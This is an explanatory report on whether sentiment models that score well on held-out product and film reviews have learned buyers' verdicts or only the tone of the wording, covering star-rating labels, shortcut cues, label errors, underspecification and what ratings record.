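# Whether a sentiment model that scores well on held-out reviews has learned how people judge products

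## What the model is trained on and what its test score measures

Sentiment analysis is the automatic sorting of text by the opinion it expresses. Customer reviews are popular training data because most come with a star rating, so a program can learn from millions of them without anyone having to read and label them first. Businesses use these programs to track complaints and summarize what buyers think of a product. The simplest version of the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the best models now do this correctly for about 96% of reviews they weren't trained on.

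A model could score well on held-out reviews because it has learned how people judge products, or because it has learned only to recognise pleased sentences, which pleased buyers usually write. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what goes into the model and what counts as a right answer on the test.

### From general text to a review classifier

Nearly all current classifiers start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text in general. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a collection of books and English Wikipedia, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026). In *EuroBERT*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent use of the same procedure. They gathered 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from text in 15 languages and computer code, hid half of the tokens for most of the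 training, and adjusted the model's internal weights so that it got better at filling the gaps. Chat models such as GPT and Claude are first trained in a similar way, but they always predict the next word. No ratings are supplied as labels at this stage, but web text is full of reviews, and a model that can continue "the battery died after a week and" has already learned a good deal about how complaints usually go.

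One way to turn a pretrained model into a review classifier is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. The builders attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal summary of a review into one number per class, z₁ to z_K, and turn those numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For each training review, the procedure computes a penalty, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct label y, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The penalty is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Boizard and colleagues typically ran 10,000 of these steps, with 32 examples in each. The penalty depends only on the label and the model's probability for it, not on how the model arrived at that probability, so the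 model can reduce it by using any feature of the text that helps predict the label.

The other way is prompting, which gives the model a written instruction and leaves its weights unchanged. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) told three commercial models to "classify the sentiment of the following review as either 'positive' or 'negative'", then scored the replies against star ratings. The models were therefore asked about the sentiment of the text but scored on whether they matched the reviewer's rating. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) came closer to asking for the verdict itself by prompting GPT-4.1 to estimate the rating, from 0 to 10, that a baseball fan would give after writing a particular survey response.

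A researcher can take a prompted model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels. The probability of a two-word label such as "very positive" combines the probability of "very" with the probability that "positive" comes next. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared many such methods on five datasets, one of them film-review sentences. They found that the choice seldom changed accuracy much, except that replacing the labels with single letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

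### Stars as labels, and the held-out test

Researchers building a positive/negative dataset usually count four- and five-star reviews as positive, count one- and two-star reviews as negative, and discard three-star reviews. Rajiv and colleagues did this for Amazon product reviews. Three-star reviews are a problem because their wording varies so much. In the app-store reviews of *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), people who gave three stars often wrote in plainly positive or plainly negative language. Some researchers still keep these reviews as a "neutral" class. Thakar, Abu Sheha and Thompson (2026) did so for restaurant reviews in *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Review Dataset*, and described the star rating as a "noisy but practical proxy" for sentiment.

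For anyone who wants to know what buyers concluded about a product, the star rating is the closest thing on record, and the sentiment of the review text is a stand-in for it. *An Extensive Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (Corak, Wang and Zhang, 2026) states that its results on Amazon food reviews measure agreement with classes derived from ratings, not with sentiment as a human annotator would mark it.

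The ratings in their data are also lopsided. Of 568,454 reviews, 363,122 have five stars and only 82,037 have one or two. Without the three-star reviews, 84% of the rest are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would be right 84% of the time. Many researchers therefore balance the classes before testing, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether they did.

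Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the builders kept out of training but drew from the same source. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, took 50,000 film reviews from IMDb and used 25,000 for training, 12,500 to pick the best version of each fine-tuned model, and the last 12,500 only for the final score. This separation guards against memorising, because a model that had only stored its training reviews would fail on new ones. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) applied a stricter split to Amazon food reviews and kept whole products out of training, so that the model could not rely on other reviews of the same product. The test reviews still came from Amazon, and from reviewers with the same habits of writing and rating.

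The separation between training and test data is less certain for prompted models. Cook and Song say they cannot rule out that the models they tested were trained on the public datasets.

### Three things a model might be tracking

A model that does well on such a test could be following any of three things.

- **Sentence sentiment** is how positive or negative the wording of a text is, whatever the wording is about.
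- **The verdict** is the reviewer's own overall judgement of the product, usually given as a star rating.
- **Product quality** is how good the product is by tests or by the standards of buyers in general, which one reviewer may get wrong.

The three kinds of model give the same answer on most reviews. For example, they agree on "Boils fast, looks great, love it", a five-star review of a kettle that is in fact good. Their answers differ on three invented kettle reviews.

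A five-star kettle review mostly describes the buyer's previous kettle: "My last kettle was a disgrace. It leaked, it screamed, it made the tea taste of plastic. Then I bought this one."

A one-star review reads, "Gorgeous box, a beautiful shade of green, and the seller answered every question within the hour. I only wish it boiled water."

*Rude courier, one star.* "The courier was insolent and left the parcel in the rain. The kettle works."

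| Review | Sentence sentiment | Verdict | Product quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old kettle | Negative | Positive | Unsettled: an average kettle would also delight this buyer |
| Lovely box | Positive | Negative | Probably poor, unless this one kettle was a dud |
| Rude courier | Negative | Negative | Sound, as far as one buyer can tell |

A held-out test uses star ratings as the correct answers. A model that followed sentence sentiment would fail on the reviews about the old kettle and the lovely box but pass on the one about the courier. A model that predicted the kettle's quality would fail on the courier review. That reviewer judged only the delivery, not the kettle, but the test still uses the rating because it is the dataset's only record of the reviewer's verdict.

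Product quality is the hardest of the three to learn from this kind of training, because the label never refers to it. A model could learn it only indirectly, to the extent that good products get good ratings.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers began using ratings as free labels in the early 2000s. Turney's 2002 paper, *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, did not yet use training labels. For every phrase containing an adjective or adverb, Turney measured how much more strongly it was associated with the word "excellent" than with the word "poor". He then averaged these scores over the review and classed it as a recommendation if the average was positive. This method measures only sentence sentiment, but it matched the reviewer's verdict on 74% of 410 Epinions reviews, with accuracy ranging from 84% for cars to 66% for films.

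In the same year Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, trained classifiers on film reviews and took the reviewers' own numerical ratings as the truth. Their best system looked only at which single words occurred in a review, and it reached 82.9%. In 2003 Dave, Lawrence and Pennock, in *Mining the peanut gallery*, brought the method to product reviews, which they called "self-tagged" because the authors had rated them already: thumbs up or down on the electronics site C|net, stars on Amazon. Their basic classifier gave each word or phrase f a score between −1 and 1,

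score(f) = [p(f | positive) − p(f | negative)] / [p(f | positive) + p(f | negative)],

where p(f | positive) is how large a share of the text of positive reviews f makes up. It then added up the scores in a new review and read the answer off the sign of the total. With three-word phrases it reached 88.7% on C|net product categories absent from its training, where "always positive" would have scored 76.3%. On a balanced test their best method got 85.8%.

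Dave and colleagues' list of the strongest positive words includes "camera" alongside "great" and "easy". Cameras made up a large part of the collection and most camera reviews were favourable, so the word predicted approval. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about is called a shortcut. Dave and colleagues also saw that a review's tone can differ from its verdict. They observed that a review containing the words "the only problem is" is probably positive, although the sentence containing them probably is not. Their list of unsolved difficulties includes reviewers who compare a bad experience with one product to a good one with another, as in the old-kettle review. By 2005 researchers were also working on finer scales than positive and negative, as in Pang and Lee's *Seeing stars*.

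### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Pretrained models have since come close to a perfect score on the two-way task. Kościałkowski and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Divide (Text) and Conquer (Sentiment)*, call it "almost-solved" and worked instead on three classes, with data that included Amazon reviews of headphones. *GTA* (2025) reports results on five classes for single sentences from film reviews. People who read those sentences assigned the labels, so the test measures sentence sentiment by design and doesn't include the reviewer's verdict on the film.

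| What people reviewed | Possible answers | Model | Held-out accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2 | RoBERTa (2019), fine-tuned | 94.8% | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Films | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), prompted | 96.5% | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Amazon products, in French | 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 95.4–96.8% | Rajiv and colleagues |
| Amazon products, in Japanese | 2 | The same three | 96.0–96.2% | Rajiv and colleagues |
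| Restaurants | 3 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 80.1% | Thakar and colleagues |
| Headphones | 3 | Several small models | 77–83% | Kościałkowski and Marcinkowski |
| Amazon products, several languages | 5 | EuroBERT, largest version, fine-tuned | 63.2% | Boizard and colleagues |
| Amazon food | 5 | BERT, fine-tuned | 78.8% | *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* |
| Film sentences | 5 | Language models, fine-tuned | about 62% | *GTA* |

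On Amazon products, accuracy falls from about 96% on a two-way test to about 63% on a five-way test, with different models but the same collection of reviews. The fall is steep, but it would be a mistake to read it as a failure of judgement, because a five-way test gives no credit for answering four when the buyer gave five. Thakar and colleagues also point out that a three-star customer may write almost exactly what a two-star or four-star customer writes, so probably no reader could get every rating right from the text alone. The two-way scores are flattering because the ambiguous middle ratings were discarded. The food figure is flattering too, because about 64% of all reviews in that collection have five stars, and answering "five" every time would be right for most of them.

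On the French product reviews, the three commercial models each misjudged only 2 of 250 negative reviews, but between 14 and 21 of 250 positive ones. Rajiv and colleagues read those errors and found that 67 to 79% contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème", typically from a satisfied buyer who mentioned a fault. This suggests that the models gave more weight to the tone of a review than to the buyer's overall verdict. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers examined only the errors, and "mais" is so common in French that it may be just as frequent in the reviews the models got right.

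The Japanese reviews support the opposite conclusion. An older and smaller model, mDeBERTa, misclassified 39 negative reviews as positive. Nearly all were worded politely or indirectly, and some praised the product's design before reporting that it broke down. The commercial models classified 82 to 85% of those reviews correctly. They must have used more than the pleasant opening, but a later complaint in the same review is also wording, and a model that gauges tone better could have caught it.

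From here on, this report counts a model as having learned the verdict to the extent that its answers follow the verdict when the usual cues do not. The main cue is sentence sentiment, and the others are shortcuts like "camera". A model can meet this standard in part. It might handle a comparison to an old kettle, for example, and still get sarcasm wrong. It doesn't need to know how good the product is, so "negative" is the right answer to the courier review. Ordinary reviews can't show whether a model meets the standard, because their cues and verdicts agree. The evidence has to come from disagreement cases, which are reviews whose sentence sentiment is the opposite of their verdict, such as the old kettle and lovely box reviews.

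## Why held-out accuracy barely separates tone from judgement

A held-out test can distinguish a model that has learned tone from one that has learned verdicts only through reviews in which tone and verdict disagree. If the test contains few of these reviews, the two models' scores may differ very little.

### The size of the gap

Suppose a test has two possible answers and is given to two idealised classifiers. Rule V always gives the reviewer's verdict, rule T always gives the sentence sentiment, and they differ on a share d of the reviews. Suppose also that a share n of the labels are wrong, perhaps because some buyers took one star to be the top mark, and that these errors are equally common whether or not V and T agree.

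Rule V misses only where the label is wrong:

accuracy of V = 1 − n

Rule T does exactly as well as V on the reviews where they agree. On the rest it gives the opposite of the verdict, so it scores only when the label happens to be wrong as well:

accuracy of T = (1 − d)(1 − n) + dn = 1 − n − d(1 − 2n)

The gap between them is d(1 − 2n).

| Test set | d | n | Accuracy of V | Accuracy of T | Gap |
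|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 6% | 3% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 5.6 points |
| Mixed reviews filtered out | 1% | 3% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.9 points |
| Disagreement cases only | 100% | 3% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 94 points |

Discarding three-star reviews probably moves a test from the first row towards the second, because people who praise and complain about a product in the same review often give it a middle rating.

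A gap of 0.9 points is easy to miss. On a test of 1,000 reviews, the usual 95% margin of error around a score of 96% is about 1.2 points either way, so the test can't distinguish 96.1% from 97.0%. Two models scored on separate samples would need about 6,000 reviews each to show the difference reliably. Running V and T on the same 1,000 reviews would be far more sensitive, since they would differ on about ten and V would be right on nearly all of those. But a builder has only one model and one score, with no rule V to run. Small tests are common in the field. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that for several tasks in a popular set of language benchmarks, most attempted comparisons with the best models used too few examples. Rajiv and colleagues tested on 500 French product reviews, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points.

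On disagreement cases alone, a few dozen reviews would be enough, so researchers look for such reviews or write them by editing ordinary ones.

### Realistic values for d and n

The 3% for wrong labels is close to a published estimate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a simple word-based classifier to flag reviews whose rating looked wrong, then showed each flagged review to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. They found errors in 2.9% of labels in the IMDb film-review test set and 3.9% in a collection of Amazon product reviews.

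These figures are less reliable than they look. Of the 725 film reviews counted as errors, a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173, and there was no majority for the rest. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports a second check of the flagged reviews under a new procedure. For the Amazon reviews, agreement between workers rose from 0.014, barely above chance, to 0.556, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

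A worse problem for the formula is that some of what Northcutt and colleagues measured as n may really be d. Disagreement cases would be expected among the reviews on which a word-based classifier contradicts the rating, and if three workers miss the joke in a sarcastic one-star review, it counts as a labelling error. The assumption that wrong labels fall evenly on both kinds of review is therefore doubtful. Conversely, at least three of the five workers upheld the rating on 585 of the 1,310 flagged film reviews. Those 585 make up 2.3% of the test set, and some are surely disagreement cases, although the classifier may have misjudged others for unrelated reasons.

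The 6% for d is illustrative, not measured. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, read 500 sentences from Kindle Store reviews, all containing a word associated with good or bad ratings. In 16 of them (3.2%), the sentiment did not fit the rating of the whole review. This is only a hint about d, because they had already dropped three-star reviews and were reading single sentences rather than whole reviews.

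Sarcasm alone could make tone and judgement differ in several per cent of reviews. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a toy model in which one product reviewer in ten is sarcastic and writes in a positive tone about things they dislike. If half of all reviewers dislike the product, 5% of reviews have a positive tone but a negative judgement. In this toy model, a sincere fan and a sarcastic critic can write the same text, which no reader could tell apart. Rule V's 97% may therefore be out of reach for any model given only the review.

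### Underspecification

When disagreement cases are rare, training only weakly favours rule V over rule T, even though V scores slightly higher and training looks for the lowest penalty. Consider a training set of 25,000 film reviews, the size that Valdes Gonzalez used, and suppose that d is 1% and n is 3%. A model that follows tone will contradict nearly 1,000 of the training labels. About 740 of these are wrong labels on ordinary reviews, from which there is nothing to learn. Only about 240 are correctly labelled disagreement cases, and these are of different kinds, so a model that has learned to interpret comparisons with an old kettle still has to learn sarcasm.

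D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which relying on a shortcut raises the score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' opinion, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and every training run would learn the same shortcut. In an underspecified procedure, a sound rule may be among the top scorers, but the held-out score doesn't distinguish it from the others. The rule the model learns can depend on the random seed, which fixes its starting weights and the order of its training examples.

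Tone and verdict fall between these two situations. Following tone never scores better than following the verdict, so a model can score well without following tone. But as d shrinks towards zero, the two rules come to score equally well, and the choice between them becomes underspecified.

The clearest evidence comes from a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on this task 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful models used grammar,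 while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. Standard scores again fell within about one point of each other, and they had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with scores on a test where relying on shared words gives wrong answers. The correlation was higher for misspelled text, at about 0.4, so the standard score is sometimes informative.

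Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the same pattern and traced its cause further. They pretrained 278 small models, differing only in their seed, on artificial statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate an angle from four cities, all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model answered 89% of held-out questions of this kind correctly. On questions that mixed the two regions, the models' best results ranged from 7% to 50%, and the models that failed had done as well on single-region questions as those that succeeded.

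Yang and Park next trained two of the poor models to copy the internal activations of a good one, which raised their scores on mixed questions to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs left them at about 7%. The useful difference was in how the models represented the cities, and their ordinary answers hardly reflected it.

None of these experiments used reviews, and the models were far smaller than current commercial ones. The experiments show that models with equal scores can follow different rules, but not how often this happens in sentiment analysis.

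### Competency problems

A dataset can also make single words so informative that a model hardly needs the rest of the sentence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for language tasks: no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. In a balanced two-way test, this means that

p(positive | word) = 0.5

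for every word, including "amazing". They reason that a competent reader knows "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so judges by the combination of words. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem.

In real reviews, words like "amazing" are far from evenly split between positive and negative texts. Gardner and colleagues model this bias as a collector who draws texts from a perfectly balanced pool and discards a share r of the negative ones containing "amazing". For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share of texts with the word is 1/(2 − r). That share is one half if r is 0, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

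Their test for such words is a standard one. If a word occurs k times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences are in positive texts, then

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/k)

A word with 60 of its 100 occurrences in positive reviews has a z-statistic of 2. If it has 600 of 1,000, the share is the same but z is 6.3. Among thousands of words, some will appear unusually often in positive or negative reviews by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a high threshold, which is a z of about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words.

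Gardner and colleagues first applied the test to a sentence-pair dataset like the one in the BERT experiments, and a very large number of words exceeded the threshold. A model fine-tuned on that dataset had picked up the imbalance. When given a single word, it assigned the associated label up to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the most imbalanced words than for the least imbalanced. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input. The model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. They also ran the test on IMDb film reviews and on edited versions with reversed labels, and found much the same imbalance in both sets.

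The statistic identifies cues that a model could use, but can't show whether the model has used them. It also doesn't distinguish words of praise like "amazing" from names like "Spielberg".

### Three origins of a shortcut

To tell such words apart, one has to ask why each of them predicts the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a factor Z that should make no difference, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict its rating. Write X(z) for the text as it would have read if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

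f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Replacing the comedian Adam Sandler with the romantic lead Hugh Grant, for example, should leave the predicted rating alone.

An invariant model would make the same prediction if the same person had written the review about the same film in another genre, but nobody can observe that other review. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out checks that an invariant model would pass on ordinary data, though a model can pass them without being invariant. The right check depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. A reviewer's verdict shapes the text, so among reviews with the same star rating, an invariant model's predictions should not vary with genre. Votes on whether a review is helpful need a different check, because readers vote after reading the text.

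Veitch and colleagues name two ways an irrelevant factor can become associated with the label: a common cause and selection. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, in which the label itself generates the cue.

A label can generate a cue. For example, if a shop asked everyone who gave one or two stars to include an order number in the review, order numbers would predict bad ratings almost perfectly, although they have nothing to do with what the buyer thought.

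In an example from Veitch and colleagues, fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do. The audience is then a common cause of both the rating and the kind of film under review, so the word "wedding" predicts a good score even though weddings did not improve any film.

Selection happens when someone assembles the data. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. The word "zombie" will predict a high rating in this dataset but may predict nothing in the full catalogue.

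A random split between training and test data preserves all three. The test reviews come from the same shop, audiences and filter, so a model that relies on the shortcut still scores well. Wang and Culotta showed this with a simple word-based classifier for sentences from film and Kindle reviews. They removed words like "Spielberg", which goes with good reviews because the director's films are popular, and kept words like "wonderful". They then measured how well the classifier ranked positive sentences above negative ones. Performance rose by up to 20 points on films and 30 on Kindle reviews where the removed words had been misleading, and fell by about 20 points where they had been helpful. The helpful cases were more numerous, so the combined score went down, and a builder who looked only at that score would have put "Spielberg" back.

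Grunenwald and colleagues added a shortcut to IMDb film reviews by inserting Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones, in 5% of cases. They then trained a classifier on top of a small pretrained model, and its held-out accuracy was 75.5%. When they added the name that matched the label to every test review, accuracy rose to 87.0%, and with the misleading name it fell to 57.4%. A reader couldn't infer this 30-point range from the held-out accuracy alone. Invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to discard unstable cues, narrowed the range but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews.

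### Is tone a shortcut?

Like the order number, a sentence's sentiment is a result of the verdict, because people who like a product tend to write pleased sentences. Yet it seems odd to call it cheating when a model treats "amazing" as a sign of approval, since a human reader would do the same.

Gardner and colleagues accept part of this. They say that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but a distraction if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They still class every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious.

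Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to that last step. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if reviewers happen to like pizza. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The two correlations look the same in a table of counts, but they have different causes.

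Eisenstein supports the objection with a miniature grammar that produces sentences from a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For every word to be uninformative by itself, topic and sentiment must be unrelated, and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation. "Great" would then be as common in complaints ("wasn't great") as in praise ("was great"). Natural collections of reviews are unlikely to be so balanced. Even if they were, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of every sentence containing it. So a word that predicts the label isn't necessarily a shortcut, and even a word that doesn't predict the label may help determine it. Eisenstein concludes that counts alone can't identify the harmful cues, and that someone has to supply knowledge of the task.

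*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues on which the label partly depends. It would be wrong to require that a cue of the second kind predict nothing, or that changing it make no difference. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that even a non-causal correlation can be reliable. Tides and brightness at night both follow the phases of the moon, so one can predict the other, although changing the tide would not brighten the sky.

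Eisenstein's objection is convincing. Tone is evidence of a reviewer's verdict, often the best evidence in the review, and a model that didn't use it would predict buyers' opinions poorly. A sentiment model should be faulted for following tone when the rest of the text contradicts it. For example, "gorgeous box" is a reason to expect a favourable rating, but not if the reviewer also says the kettle doesn't boil water.

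### What a good score leaves open

The calculation with V and T establishes that a tone-follower could score well. It cannot establish that any given model is one. Real models probably lie between the two rules, and their scores combine different kinds of mistake. If a model gets a share q of disagreement cases right and misreads a share m of the other reviews, then

accuracy = 1 − n − (1 − 2n)[(1 − q)d + m(1 − d)]

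With d at 6% and n at 3%, a model that follows tone perfectly and gets every disagreement case wrong would score 91.4%. So would a model that gets all of those cases right but misreads 6.4% of ordinary reviews.

Higher scores can be more informative, but only if d, the share of disagreement cases, is known. With the same 6% of disagreement cases and 3% of wrong labels, a model that scores 96% must be following the verdict in at least 82% of the disagreement cases. If d is only 1%, a model could score 96% without getting any of them right. Measuring d requires labelling sentence sentiment separately from the verdict, because star ratings record only the verdict.

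## What star ratings record and how much of it the review text contains

Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, compared the tone of the text with the star rating in 16,156 English-language reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions, written between 2010 and 2023. They used a pretrained model adapted to Twitter posts to label each text negative, neutral or positive without seeing the stars, and they counted three stars as neutral. The text's label differed from the rating's for 3,005 reviews, or 18.6%.

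### Six kinds of mismatch

The researchers named each kind of mismatch after the habit they thought lay behind it.

| Name | Text | Stars | Share of mismatches | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Rater | Positive | 3 | 38.4% | 7.1% |
| Obligatory 5-Star | Neutral | 4 or 5 | 28.3% | 5.3% |
| Frustrated Neutral | Negative | 3 | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Polite Inflator | Negative | 4 or 5 | 7.3% | 1.4% |
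| Harsh Deflator | Neutral | 1 or 2 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Punitive Rater | Positive | 1 or 2 | 3.7% | 0.7% |

Only Polite Inflators and Punitive Raters wrote text whose sentiment was the opposite of their star ratings. Their reviews make up about 2% of the total, or slightly more once three-star reviews are dropped. If tone and verdict truly disagree in that share of reviews and 3% of labels are wrong, a classifier that always followed tone would score about 95% on a two-way test, compared with 97% for one that always followed the verdict.

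These shares are rough because the model that labelled the text makes many mistakes. On 300 hand-labelled reviews, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Even if every star rating had matched a human reader's judgment of the text, the model's errors would have produced a mismatch of about 17%, close to the 18.6% that Abaiyan and colleagues found. They did not check any of the mismatched reviews by hand, and they acknowledge that some may be model errors.

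Reviewers with more than 100 contributions produced mismatches about twice as often as those with five or fewer, and the rate was 26.3% for museums, against 12.8% for national parks. Classifier error could also explain some of these differences, if experienced reviewers and museum visitors write in a drier style. But reviews that praised a place and gave it three stars made up 40.4% of the experienced reviewers' mismatches and 27.4% of the novices', which suggests that experienced reviewers are stricter with their stars.

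Film ratings also support that reading, without relying on a text classifier. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (2025) reports that experienced raters gave lower ratings than novices to more than 98% of films. Correcting for this difference reversed the order of more than 8% of the film pairs compared and brought the ratings closer to outside measures of quality. The same sentence of praise may therefore go with four stars from one person and three from another, and a model given only the sentence cannot determine which person wrote it.

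### How well people can guess a rating from the text

A model's errors are easier to interpret when we know how well people guess ratings from the same kind of text. For *The Rating Game* (2015), Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy collected IMDb film reviews with ratings from 1 to 10 and removed those whose text mentioned the rating. Five paid workers guessed the reviewer's rating for each remaining review, and three trained readers did the same for 317 of them.

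Each group's average guess for a review missed the author's rating by a mean of 0.96 points. About 80% of these averages were right or one point off, and just over 5% were more than two points off. Individual readers did a little worse. The trained readers missed by an average of 1.05 points and the paid workers by 1.15. The paid workers had an advantage, because the researchers dismissed anyone who often missed the author's rating by more than two points on a set of test reviews.

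The two groups of readers also agreed with each other more than with the authors. Their average guesses correlated at 0.94 with each other, but at only 0.84 and 0.85 with the authors' ratings. Both groups apparently got much the same impression from each review, and that impression differed slightly from the author's rating. In particular, the authors used the ends of the scale more than the readers expected.

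Borgholt and colleagues also trained a simple model that used only the words in each review. Its average error in predicting the reviewers' ratings was 1.66 points when it was trained on those ratings, and slightly lower, 1.60, when it was trained on the paid workers' guesses. That model is now far out of date, but the human results still give some idea of what text can reveal. Once the middle ratings are removed, an error of one or two points on a ten-point scale would rarely turn a positive review into a negative one. This helps explain how current models can reach 96% on the two-way task while missing many exact ratings.

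### What moves a rating besides quality

Some of the gap between text and rating comes from circumstances that a reviewer may never mention, such as whether the website asks for the stars or the text first. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 219 people to recall a recent restaurant meal that had either satisfied or dissatisfied them. Some rated the meal from 1 to 5 before writing about it, and the others wrote first.

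People gave more extreme ratings when they rated a meal before writing the review. Good meals averaged 4.86 among people who rated first and 4.21 among people who wrote first, and bad meals averaged 1.87 and 2.24, respectively. A second experiment, with 232 people, showed the same pattern with slightly smaller differences. People who rated first said they had relied more on their feelings, and those who relied more on feelings reported less mental effort. In a third experiment, the effect was stronger for meals eaten for pleasure than for meals eaten just to satisfy hunger.

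The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size, because the reported standard deviation of 0.92 is impossible for ratings between 1 and 5 that average 4.86. Wang and colleagues also compared nearly 7 million ratings from Yelp, which asks for stars first, with about 809,000 from the film site Letterboxd, which asks for the review first. Yelp's ratings cluster more at one and five stars. But Yelp users mostly rate local businesses and Letterboxd users rate films, so the order of the questions may have little to do with the difference.

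Price also affects ratings. *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why*, a news article from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes six studies that the marketing researcher Ying Zeng and colleagues published in November 2025. People rated products they had used, such as power banks, projectors and maps, and a separate group of possible buyers then interpreted the ratings. The raters were harsher on expensive products. The buyers did not allow for this, so they underestimated the quality of those products. Zeng's explanation is that a rating reflects "the quality-to-price ratio" and not quality alone. The article gives no effect sizes.

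*Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?* attributes the effect of price more to expectations. On a Japanese hotel-booking site, price had a larger effect on ratings when guests were less certain about a hotel's quality beforehand. This suggests that a high price leads guests to expect a better hotel, which makes them easier to disappoint. Getting a bargain was not a main reason for a higher rating. *Harvesting Ratings* cites several earlier studies in which lower prices improved ratings, so the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, though its cause is disputed.

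A review that says "comfortable bed, small bathroom" could come from a delighted guest who paid little or a disappointed one who paid a lot. If the guest doesn't mention the price, the text contains only part of what decided the rating.

### Ratings and expert tests

If ratings depend on price, mood and the layout of a form, they may be a poor guide to how good a product is. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products. The two agreed poorly, and the user ratings also failed to predict the products' resale prices.

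According to CU Boulder's (2016) summary of the result, when two products were compared, the one with the higher average user rating on Amazon did better in the expert tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The products included car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms, and most buyers cannot test the most important property of these at home.

Two replies questioned what this means. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, raised statistical objections and argued that a low correlation is unsurprising because buyers differ and use products in different circumstances. The other reply, *Imperfect Progress*, called the conclusions overstated and pointed out that few people consult Consumer Reports. But Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later repeated the comparison and again found a poor correlation. The low agreement therefore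 seems real, although it doesn't show that the buyers were wrong. A tester may score a vacuum cleaner mainly on suction, while a buyer with a bad back cares more about its weight.

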